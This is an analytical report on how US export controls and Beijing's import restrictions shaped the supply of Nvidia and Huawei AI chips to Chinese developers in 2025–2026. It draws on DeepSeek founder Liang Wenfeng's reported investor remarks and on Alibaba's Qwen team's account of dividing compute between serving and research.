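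The Financial Times gave a different explanation in August. Three unnamed sources told it that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but had run into persistent technical problems. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025), a summary of the story on Investing.com, reports that these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May. DeepSeek then used Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for serving.

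According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Huawei chips after R1's release. If this is right, training was delayed largely because DeepSeek tried to follow Beijing's wishes, and the American licence requirement was at most an indirect cause.

The two accounts are compatible because one is mainly about serving R2 and the other is about training it. Both rely on anonymous sources. Nvidia's lost sales and H3C's notice are much better documented. They establish that H20s were scarce in China, but not how much the shortage delayed DeepSeek.

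### Licences without orders

The US government reversed its position in July 2025 and began issuing H20 licences, which a few of Nvidia's customers in China received, according to Fortune (2025). In August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said later that month that the government had not published a regulation to put this into effect. Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended in July.

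By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Beijing required a security review of Nvidia's processors and urged AI companies to buy Chinese chips in the meantime. Officials had also been asking companies to justify their H20 orders, according to notes on a Financial Times story posted to the chip-industry forum SemiWiki. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, says the pressure amounted to an instruction not to buy, and that Nvidia stopped making the chip.

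Nvidia sold few H20s after the reversal. VectorShift's summary of the company's results for August to October 2025 puts H20 sales at about $50 million, or some 4,000 chips at the 2024 price, so Brookings slightly overstates the case when it writes that Nvidia never sold any. The $50 million is less than 1% of the $8 billion that Nvidia had expected to lose in a single quarter under the American restriction. The summary attributes the missing orders to geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Some customers may have preferred Chinese chips by then, though that preference is hard to separate from official pressure.

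### The conditions on the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales again, because the H200 has almost seven times the H20's arithmetic speed and is a strong chip for training. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred.

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued in a BIS press release that selling it under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

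Under the conditions, an exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of its total shipments to customers in the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter had to name remote users with headquarters in China or seven other places. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment before the shipment left the United States.

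The testing requirement meant that the chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia, had to pass through the United States. On the day the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% duty on such chips entering the country on their way to foreign customers. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the rule and the duty together carried out Trump's plan to take 25% of the revenue.

One licence condition could be a particular problem for open-weight developers. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, if the buyer rents out computing power, nobody may transfer model weights trained on the chips to a user the licence does not name, unless BIS authorises it. Read literally, this could stop a start-up that rents H200s from a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model trained on them. It is unclear how BIS would apply the condition to weights that anyone can download.

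The rule also limited case-by-case review to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted to buy H200s for its own data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, still faced the old policy's presumption of denial.

### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

The US government approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200. According to Brookings, none had bought any by mid-May 2026, because Beijing would not allow it. On 14 July, Kessler told a US House committee that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, and called the quantity trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

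By then Beijing was preparing to let in a limited number of H200s. The Information reported in July that officials had told several companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, that they could get permission to buy some for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for serving models. This division makes technical sense because Chinese chips lag further behind in training, while a chip with modest arithmetic speed can serve models well if its memory is fast enough.

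ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). James understood that each company's American licence allowed up to 100,000 chips but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its forecast for the quarter to October, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

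Reuters reported on 5 November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). The number came from two people familiar with the matter. Another source said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips in recent months. Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

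These numbers are large by the standards of Chinese AI training. A company with 10,000 H200s could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's V3 in 11 days if the chips ran at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s. Measured by TPP, 600,000 H200s have the same processing power as 600,000 H100s, and about four times that of all the H20s that Nvidia shipped in 2024.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. That would be only $4,000 each for 600,000 chips. At a more realistic $35,000 each, it would pay for about 70,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high. If all 600,000 came under licence, the American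 cap also means that Nvidia must have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to customers in the United States.

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included none. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of these sales, had resigned the week before. The board reinstated him on 23 November but had also set up a committee to oversee national security risks and export compliance (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Beijing's refusal to admit the chips would have been reason enough to stop shipping them, and the new scrutiny of Nvidia in Washington may have contributed.

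Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. An order does not guarantee delivery, but the companies would probably not have placed these orders if they had enough good alternatives.

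### Dividing the blame between Washington and Beijing

A chip can reach a Chinese developer legally only if both governments allow it. From April to July 2025, the American licence requirement stopped the H20. From August 2025, Beijing's pressure on buyers became the main obstacle, and in 2026 its import restrictions became the main obstacle to the H200. If the report from Hong Kong is accurate, hundreds of thousands of training chips were waiting for Chinese approval. They would already have passed the American licensing process, because the United States applies its China controls to Hong Kong.

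By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on mainland China's black market, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. This is good evidence that mainland buyers wanted the chips and could not get enough of them. But the whole increase can't be attributed to American controls, because a huge stock of the same chip was sitting across the border.

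Brookings argues that Chinese officials learned from the H20 that Washington would keep changing the rules. The US government had allowed the chip, barred it in April 2025 once Chinese companies were using it to run DeepSeek's models, and then allowed it again. Officials could reasonably expect the same to happen with the H200. If so, American policy helped cause Beijing's restrictions, and a developer that went without H200s in 2026 did so partly because of the H20 ban.

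But Brookings also describes a motive that does not depend on American export controls. It compares Beijing's chip policy with China's long exclusion of Visa and Mastercard from domestic payments, which gave the state-backed network UnionPay time to become a strong competitor. If Beijing wants a domestic chip industry for similar reasons, it might eventually have limited Nvidia's sales even without the controls. Trump similarly said of the missing H200 orders that China "chose not to" buy because it wanted to develop its own chips.

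Brookings infers these motives from what Beijing did, and the record supports parts of both explanations. Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, so Beijing was not yet keeping Nvidia out. It became much more restrictive after Washington barred the H20. Yet regulators were reportedly steering DeepSeek towards Huawei soon after January 2025, which suggests that Beijing was already trying to replace American chips. That earlier push was probably influenced by American controls too, since they had threatened China's supply of those chips since 2022.

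Even if Beijing had approved the imports, US rules would still have barred Chinese companies from buying Blackwell chips, and the H200s came with the duty, the cap and the conditions on their use. But the 600,000 chips would have made a large difference. They equal more than half of the compute that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to be able to rent abroad at the end of 2026, about a million H100-equivalents according to Kok and colleagues. Alibaba could have gained directly as an approved buyer. Start-ups without their own allocation would have depended on cloud companies to rent them some of the new capacity.

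## DeepSeek in 2026: Huawei chips and a founder's account of the shortage

In July 2024, half a year before R1 made DeepSeek famous, its founder Liang Wenfeng told a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the interview as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race* (2024). High-Flyer then provided all of DeepSeek's funding, and Liang had no plans to raise outside capital.

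In the same interview he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to learning less from the same data. A chip ban hurts such developers more, but part of their need for chips comes from their own methods, which have little to do with export rules. V3's low training cost suggests that DeepSeek had closed much of this gap by the end of 2024.

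Liang gave no chip numbers in 2024. Two years later he appears to have given several, at a private meeting with investors.

### An unconfirmed transcript

In late July 2026 a Chinese text of about 34,000 characters spread online. It records a meeting dated 20 May, at which Liang spoke and took questions for three hours and 44 minutes. Huxiu published the text in *Liang Wenfeng Investor Meeting* (2026), warning that speech-recognition software had produced it, an AI had tidied it up, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Huxiu had not heard the recording and cautioned that names and numbers could be wrong. Fred Gao, who translated the text into English, could not authenticate it either. Some errors are obvious, such as Liang's apparent mention of a "V3.2 Flash" when DeepSeek's Flash model belongs to the V4 series.

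There is good evidence that the meeting took place and that the text gives its substance. ChainCatcher described the investor meeting in June, before the leak. Li and Wen (2026) report in *What Was Discussed at Liang Wenfeng's Closed-Door Meeting* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the content. Bloomberg could not verify the text, but its story in Fortune (2026) cites people who said Liang had suspended a second funding round, partly out of frustration at online reports of his remarks. The individual numbers are less certain, because one misheard digit would change them.

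DeepSeek was also using the meeting to raise its first outside money. The round was for more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. He therefore had a reason to blame the company's lag on a lack of compute, which money can help to fix, rather than on weak research. But Liang also told the investors that he would struggle to spend what they gave him. That statement is more credible because it was a poor way to attract investment.

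### The compute Liang described

According to ifeng Tech's *Record of Liang Wenfeng's Financing Meeting* (2026), Liang said DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalents", most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He did not specify which H chip he meant. The H100, H800 and H200 all have the same total processing performance (TPP), so if he meant any of these, the figure is about 20,000 H100-equivalents by that measure.

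If most of those chips were new, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. That conflicts with SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate that DeepSeek's Hopper chips alone amounted to about 24,500 H100-equivalents. The lower figure fits better with DeepSeek's own papers, which describe 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s, or about 5,200 H100-equivalents. But Liang may have left out rented chips, chips that High-Flyer owns or chips he preferred not to mention.

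Liang said DeepSeek was two years behind the United States and had a twentieth of the compute. He presumably meant a twentieth of what one leading American company has, which would put that company's total at about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Sam Altman had said in July 2025 that OpenAI would have well over a million GPUs online by the end of that year, so DeepSeek's share may be smaller than a twentieth. The two-year estimate is even less precise, since Liang also put the lag at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, and 6 to 12 months in the same answer.

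He told investors that the largest model in the world uses about 800 billion parameters on each token, while Chinese models use tens of billions. The leading American companies keep these figures secret, so the 800 billion is his estimate. He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to train such a model, which would leave no chips for research.

These numbers are consistent with one another. On 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for its largest 2026 model, a model of that size would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations:

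6 × (800 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved with V3, 20,000 H100-equivalents would need almost nine months, which is far too long for a company that has to release competitive models several times a year and needs the same chips for all its other work. The B300, the chip in a GB300 system, does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 50,000 B300s equal about 114,000 H100s and would finish in about a month and a half.

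Liang said that DeepSeek based its models' size on what its chips could train, not on what it thought was large enough, according to Wallstreetcn's *4 Hours, 118 Answers*. It reproduces a version of the remarks obtained by Tencent's technology news site. If the transcript is accurate, no developer has described more directly how a lack of chips limited its models. Liang also said that DeepSeek's researchers could run fewer experiments than American researchers and so had fewer chances to learn.

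### Money that could not buy enough chips

Liang's policy was to buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price. He said chips were hard to find and expensive, and that if DeepSeek managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026, its purchasing department would have done extremely well. Supply therefore limited DeepSeek more than funding did, at least that year.

Yet Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of the largest size even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. Both statements can be true, because scarcity raises prices. At the black-market price of late October 2026, more than 6 million yuan for eight H200s, 50 billion yuan would buy at most 67,000 of the chips, a little over half of the 114,000 H100-equivalents that his plan requires. At the price a year earlier, it would have bought about 200,000. These figures leave out the cost of buildings, networks and electricity,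 and Liang was speaking five months before the October price. Still, they show how supply restrictions by both Beijing and Washington can make a shortage of chips look like a lack of money.

Liang said the gap in compute existed because chips were unavailable in China and because Chinese companies invested less capital than American ones. The difference in funding would have mattered even without export controls.

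His remarks on serving are harder to reconcile with a shortage. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of new equipment in ten months. Liang expects Nvidia chips to last five years, so they would earn back six times their cost. He told investors that usage would hardly change if DeepSeek doubled its prices or cut them further. Li and Wen report that he also expected demand, not compute, to eventually limit DeepSeek's income from businesses. These remarks suggest that the shortage was holding back training much more than serving.

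But he also recalled that DeepSeek had set a high price for one model because it feared too much demand, and had later cut the price to a quarter of that. DeepSeek would have had no reason to fear demand if it had plenty of idle chips. Elsewhere he said that revenue of several hundred million dollars would depend on finding both customers and more chips. DeepSeek's capacity to serve users was probably tight when that model came out and less so by May.

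Asked about post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, Liang said DeepSeek trailed American companies mainly in high-quality data prepared by people, according to a partial English translation in The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian business. He said the obstacle was time, not money or chips, and expected Chinese developers to deal with it fairly well within a year. In another answer, he called such data too expensive and said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. His answers are inconsistent about money, but he did not cite a lack of chips as the cause in either.

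At one point Liang said that neither money nor resources were a problem, and that nothing except losing his team would delay DeepSeek by more than six months or a year. This seems to contradict his statement that resources were the biggest bottleneck, unless he meant that a shortage slows the company without stopping it. Taken together, his statements suggest that he saw compute as the main reason for DeepSeek's lag, though not the only one, and thought the company could cope with the shortage.

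### What V3.2 and V4 add

DeepSeek's engineers had made a narrower version of this argument in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a December 2025 paper on an updated V3. They wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had used less computation to train it, and that they planned to close the gap with more pretraining. The explanation makes sense, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining and needs enough parameters to store them.

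DeepSeek's engineers had already increased the compute they used for post-training. The paper puts V3.2's post-training compute at more than 10% of the amount used for pretraining. If the pretraining figure is V3's 2.664 million chip-hours, post-training took over 266,000 hours on H800s, compared with 147,000 for the training that produced R1. The engineers also noted that V3.2 often needed more tokens than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to give an equally good answer. Making up for a weaker model this way takes more chip time whenever someone uses the model.

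V4 followed in 2026 in two versions, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them on each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion, uses 13 billion and trained on 32 trillion. The usual approximation gives V4-Pro's pretraining as:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Training V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as training V3. Adding V4-Flash brings the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Running at the same speed as before, the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would have needed more than five months for V4-Pro alone, so DeepSeek probably used more chips or faster ones.

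The evidence about which chips DeepSeek used is indirect. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. V4's design does not identify the chips. DeepSeek removed V3's limit of four machines per token and reorganised how the chips share the work, which would be easier with the faster links of newer hardware but also with better scheduling.

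Much of the other engineering reduces the computation and memory that long conversations need. V4 combines two kinds of attention. One merges each group of stored entries for earlier text into a single entry, then consults only some of the merged entries. The other compresses the entries much further and consults them all. In a conversation of a million tokens, V4-Pro does 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 does and stores a tenth as much. At V3's 70 kilobytes per token, the record of such a conversation would fill 70 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an H800. A tenth of that leaves room for several conversations on the chip. DeepSeek also stores the parameters of the model's experts in 4 bits, which takes half the memory of 8.

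Liang told investors that DeepSeek pursues more efficient designs so that it can train and serve larger models on a fixed number of chips, as well as to save money.

DeepSeek's own tests suggest that extra compute still matters, especially for knowledge. V4-Pro came closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge but remained behind. On reasoning, DeepSeek's engineers put the model about three to six months behind the best closed models, much less than the two-year gap Liang described to investors. V4-Flash, which has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters, did worse on knowledge but about as well on reasoning when it could write longer answers. Longer answers can therefore make up for a model's smaller size on some tasks, but they can't supply facts the model never stored.

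### Why Huawei could not fill the gap

Huawei's Ascend chips are the most important Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Liang predicted that within a year DeepSeek would show that the chips' software was no longer a problem. He said the real bottleneck was how many chips Huawei could make.

According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it had sold to China's bigger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed the Ascends more because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips". He presented the purchase mainly as support for a domestic chip industry.

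He reckoned that it takes four Huawei chips to replace one of Nvidia's. The published specifications roughly support him.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ceiling for one request to a 30-billion-parameter model (tokens/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 4.0 | 133 |
| H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 3.35 | 112 |
| B300 | about 4,500 (8-bit) | 8.0 | 267 |
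| Ascend 910C | about 800 (16-bit) | 3.2 | 107 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit) | 1.6 | 53 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 4.0 | 133 |

The figures for the 950 come from plans Huawei presented in September 2025, and the others are commonly quoted specifications. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for processing prompts. In a single conversation, its slow memory would limit it to generating text at 40% of the H20's speed. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the end of 2026, is meant for generating text and training. It would match the H20's memory speed and do arithmetic more than three times as fast.

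In 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips equal about 8,000 H100s, which would have added some 40% to the stock Liang described. But 16,000 chips is only 8% of the 200,000 he wanted for one very large model. He also expected Huawei's chips to last at most three years, compared with five for Nvidia's, because they would soon use too much electricity for the work they did.

Because each Ascend 950 is weaker than an H200, Huawei would have to make about 1.2 million of them to match the 600,000 H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 under American rules, so Huawei depends on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that its leading competitors use to print the finest circuits, because the Dutch government bars their only maker, ASML, from selling them to China. SMIC instead prints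 the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and produces more defective chips.

Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that lets it read parameters quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's supply, and BIS restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before then, but once those stocks run out they will depend on Chinese producers that are still learning to make it. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for roughly 250,000 910C chips at eight stacks each. Huawei has announced its own memory for the 950, but a new design does not by itself add factory capacity.

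Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, put the figure at about 4% and expected it to fall in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved. Huawei does not publish its output, so both estimates depend on outside guesses and could both be wrong. Even if the true figure were twice as high, Huawei would make less than a tenth of Nvidia's total, and DeepSeek has to share that supply with much larger customers.

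American policy also accounts for part of this limit. Controls on Nvidia's chips created the demand for replacements, and controls on memory and chipmaking equipment restrict how many Chinese factories can make. Without the controls, Huawei and SMIC would probably still have trailed Nvidia and TSMC, but they could have bought the missing parts and machines abroad.

### Training and serving on Ascend chips

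Even a developer with enough Ascend chips needs software that uses them well. Most AI programs rely on ready-made routines in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so engineers moving a model to Ascend have to rewrite and tune the routines that do most of the calculation. Training is harder to move than serving because it also needs routines that calculate how to adjust the model's weights, and thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. A small numerical error can ruin an entire training run, while in serving it would spoil one answer. The Ascend 910C also lacks the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used to train V3.

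Reports of training on Huawei's Ascend chips vary with the kind of training. The most prominent reported failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on them. The Information also reported that DeepSeek had chosen Huawei chips to train some of its models. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in serving models but struggling with training.

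Huawei has shown that large-scale pretraining on Ascend is possible. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed. DeepSeek's reported training hours for V3 imply 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. However, Huawei's engineers know the Ascend hardware better than any customer does, and a company selling chips has a reason to publish its successes.

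Outside Huawei, the best-documented success is in post-training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a system for adjusting all the parameters of V4 models on a large Ascend cluster. Its engineers measured which routines took the most time when they trained V4-Pro, and sped up those for attention and for keeping values in a stable range. They then trained V4-Flash on Ascend 910Cs, first to check that a long run remained stable and then to adapt the model to a specialised field. Further training a finished model takes far less compute than pretraining one, so the work does not show that DeepSeek could have pretrained V4 on Ascend chips.

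DeepSeek has been trying to make the switch to Huawei chips easier. Liang argued that Nvidia's software advantage was eroding quickly because AI can now write much of the code and because TileLang, a programming language for chip routines, lets engineers rebuild Nvidia's collection of them faster. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its main software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, describes the release as part of an exchange, since Huawei lacks a leading AI developer to prove its chips and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

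Of DeepSeek's work, serving models has moved furthest onto Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its newer V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (2026) reports that the code covers calculation, communication, memory and scheduling, and already handles large-scale traffic. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, Chu (2026) relays DeepSeek's statement that its own operations had proved the chips could deliver service of the highest standard. Chu's newspaper, the Global Times, is owned by the Chinese state, and the statement is obviously promotional, but anyone with Ascend chips can now test the code. If DeepSeek is serving a popular model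 on Huawei's chips, it can use more of its Nvidia chips for training.

DeepSeek's next step was to train on Huawei's chips. Liang called this a major priority and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. That matches Huawei's schedule for the 950DT. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027, and they consider the software already mature. If they are right about the software, the forecast depends mostly on how many chips Huawei produces. By Liang's count, one training run of the largest size would take more than twelve times as many Ascend chips as Huawei had allocated to him.

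## Alibaba's Qwen: dividing scarce chips between customers and research

Alibaba is far richer than DeepSeek, but its Qwen team competes for chips with the customers of Alibaba's cloud-computing business, the largest in China. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the team's technical lead, said publicly that serving customers left little compute for research.

### What Lin and others said at AGI-Next

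Lin was speaking on 10 January at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua University and Z.ai. In the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he estimated that American compute is ten to a hundred times "ours". He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while his own side was "relatively constrained" because meeting delivery requirements took the vast majority of its compute. The phrase "stretched thin" comes from the introduction to a second translation, Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, not from Lin. Asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin answered 20% and called that very optimistic.

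Lin's estimate of the gap is imprecise because he did not make clear whether he was comparing countries or companies. Liang Wenfeng's later figure for DeepSeek, a twentieth of the compute, falls within the same range. Lin had a reason to blame hardware for his team's position, but he also had a reason not to admit a shortage, since he worked for a cloud provider and the admission could discourage customers.

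Lin gave one example of the limits on research. In 2023 the team lacked the resources to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion, which needs about a quarter of the computation to process the same text. The team later published the small model because a junior colleague pointed out that students could afford to use it. Developers everywhere test ideas on small models, so this is only weak evidence of an unusual shortage. Lin also told the panel that reinforcement learning had not yet been fully scaled up and that the infrastructure bottleneck was global, according to Geopolitechs.

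Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening". He argued that American companies keep most of their models closed, so the success of Chinese open-weight models makes China look closer than it is. He did not blame compute for the gap, and he doubted that more compute alone would solve the problem, since a developer might spend one or two billion on a larger run and gain very little.

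Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, was more optimistic about China's chances. He said that if compute became the limit, the main bottlenecks would be software and chip production, especially lithography machines. But he thought attitudes mattered more, because Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable and focus too much on leaderboards. He also said that OpenAI had started earlier and that Chinese businesses were less willing to pay for AI.

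A chip shortage could explain some of this caution, since a team that can run only a few large experiments has good reason to choose safe ones. The late start and the weak business market are separate causes that more chips would not remove.

### How serving crowds out experiments

Growing use can quickly hurt research when a company cannot get more chips. Suppose it has 10,000 identical chips, with 5,000 serving customers, 3,000 on the main training run and 2,000 for researchers' experiments. If usage grows by 40%, serving requires another 2,000 chips, as many as the researchers have for all their experiments.

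| Invented example: number of chips | Before | After usage grows 40% | After growth, with serving 20% more efficient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serving | 5,000 | 7,000 | 5,600 |
| Main training run | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Experiments | 2,000 | 0 | 1,400 |

The company still releases its next model on time, but it has stopped testing ideas for the one after that. A rival with 100,000 chips that used half of them for serving would have 50,000 left for training and experiments. That is almost 17 times the first company's 3,000, though the rival has only ten times as many chips in total. Lin was describing this difference when he contrasted American spending on research with his own team's delivery work.

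Alibaba could turn customers away, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for chips, and some customers would not come back. Lin said that Alibaba Cloud's clients were very diverse and that his Qwen team supplied them with several types of model, including ones that filter unsafe content.

Real chips are also less interchangeable than those in the example. An H20 moved from serving to research would help reinforcement learning much more than pretraining. User demand also varies, so some serving chips are idle part of the time. *ROSE* (2026) proposes using serving chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so that one fleet could do both jobs.

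### Serving more models on fewer chips

Alibaba has reduced the number of chips it needs to run models that customers seldom use. Its cloud marketplace offers many models, and each traditionally needs its own chips, which sit idle between requests. *Aegaeon* (2025), a paper by Xiang, Li and colleagues from Peking University and Alibaba, reports that 17.7% of the marketplace's chips handled only 1.35% of requests.

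Earlier systems could share a chip between two or three models at most. Aegaeon lets more models share a chip by choosing which to run next after each token, so a new request does not have to wait for another model to finish a long answer. Switching this often would normally be too slow, because the chip has to load a different model and the stored record of its conversations. The engineers cut that overhead by 97%, partly by reusing software components and managing memory more carefully.

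In a marketplace trial, Aegaeon served dozens of models with 213 chips instead of 1,192, a saving of 82%. The method helps much less with popular models, whose chips are already busy. If Alibaba achieved the same saving on all the chips that handled 1.35% of requests, it would free about 14.5% of the marketplace's chips. That would be useful, but a fast-growing service could use up the gain within months.

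Press reports identified the chips in the trial as H20s. The 979 chips that Aegaeon saved therefore have only about as much arithmetic power as 150 H100s and would help little with pretraining.

### Spending and Alibaba's own chips

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend more than 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. *Cloud Profits Multiply* (Rao, 2026) puts its capital spending at 67.8 billion yuan in the quarter to June 2026 and 50.5 billion in the quarter to September. Spending in those two quarters equals almost a third of the three-year plan, though capital spending also covers things other than AI.

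The September figure was 60% higher than a year earlier. According to Eastmoney's *Alibaba: Capital Expenditure of 50.477 Billion Yuan* (2026), Alibaba attributed the increase to faster expansion of its computing capacity, higher prices for chip components, additional ordinary processors for AI agents and the timing of purchases. Some of the extra spending therefore went to higher prices instead of more compute.

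Alibaba could afford this for some time. Its *June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) put its cash and other liquid investments at 474.5 billion yuan, about $70 billion. Free cash flow was negative 44.7 billion yuan that quarter and negative 34.5 billion the next. At that average rate the money would last about three years, and in August the company raised another HK$80 billion by selling shares.

The division that contains Qwen's research lab and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, up from 3.4 billion a year earlier. Alibaba blamed investment in AI and the rising cost of running the Qwen app, its consumer chatbot. Cloud revenue from outside customers grew by 64%. The app, the cloud business and the research lab all need more chips as they grow.

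T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design subsidiary, is supposed to provide some of these chips. In August 2026 Alibaba Cloud began offering systems that link many of T-Head's Zhenwu M890 chips and can serve models with more than 2 trillion parameters. A newer chip, the V900, will enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027, according to Securities Times' *Alibaba's Results Are Out* (2026). T-Head has no factories, so it depends on the same scarce manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory as other Chinese designers. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, expects T-Head's supply to keep growing during 2027 and 2028, too late to have relieved the shortage Lin described.

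Lin thought Alibaba had missed an earlier chance. In 2021 its chip designers asked him whether AI models would still use the Transformer, the standard design for language models, three years later, because a new chip would take that long. He would not commit to an answer. The Transformer remained standard, and he told the summit that he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

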